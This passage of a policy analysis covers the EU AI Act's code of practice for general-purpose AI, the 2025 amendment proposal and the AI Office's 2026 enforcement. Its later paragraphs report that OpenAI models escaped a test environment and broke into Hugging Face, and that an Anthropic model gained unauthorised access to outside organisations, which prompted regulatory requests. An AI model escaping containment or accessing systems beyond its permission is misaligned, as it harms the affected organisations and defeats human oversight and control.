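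Henna Virkkunen described the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders". The wide consultation answers the charge that stakeholders were excluded, but not the charge that some had more access than others. Article 56 is a better defence. It lets the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other stakeholders "may support the process". The legislators themselves therefore gave providers the larger role.

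Providers' access brought them some of what they wanted, though outside evaluation stayed in the Code. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led Parliament's work on the Act, said providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. The charge about the workshops concerns companies that develop models, so it is not evidence of what access ITI or Leto Barone had.

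### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The industry also pressed for changes to the Act itself. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments meant to phase the Act in more gradually, strengthen legal certainty and reduce burdens, especially for smaller companies, according to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025). In April 2026 ITI and other associations issued a joint statement on the proposal, published by BSA, calling for a framework "conducive to innovation". This was again a collective position and doesn't show Leto Barone's own views.

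The amendments gave systemic-risk providers little relief. 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the postponed rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028, and that the amendments added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The AI Office's powers over GPAI providers began on schedule.

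The Office can demand documents as well as evaluate models, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. But the unit in charge had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

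The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for systemic-risk providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have prepared.

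By then the AI Office had a serious case before it. In July OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and added that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

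The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed in November that the Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every time a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. Both companies have signed the Code, which may reduce paperwork but does not protect signatories from investigation after an incident.

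According to Virkkunen, the AI Office's requests also covered external evaluation. The Office's October page on evaluators calls their involvement a "key element" of assessing and mitigating systemic risk and cites Article 55(1)(b), which does not mention external evaluators. If the Office applies that reading to Meta and other companies that have not signed the Code, they may also need outside evaluators or a strong justification for not using them. The associations' complaint about scope would then matter more than it did in 2025, when a company could avoid the requirement by not signing.

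The incidents have also exposed a legal uncertainty that the associations did not raise in May 2025. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires providers to address risks that arise from a model's development. The AI Office's power to act when a model escapes during a test could depend on which provision prevails, and neither the Code nor the guidelines can override the Act.
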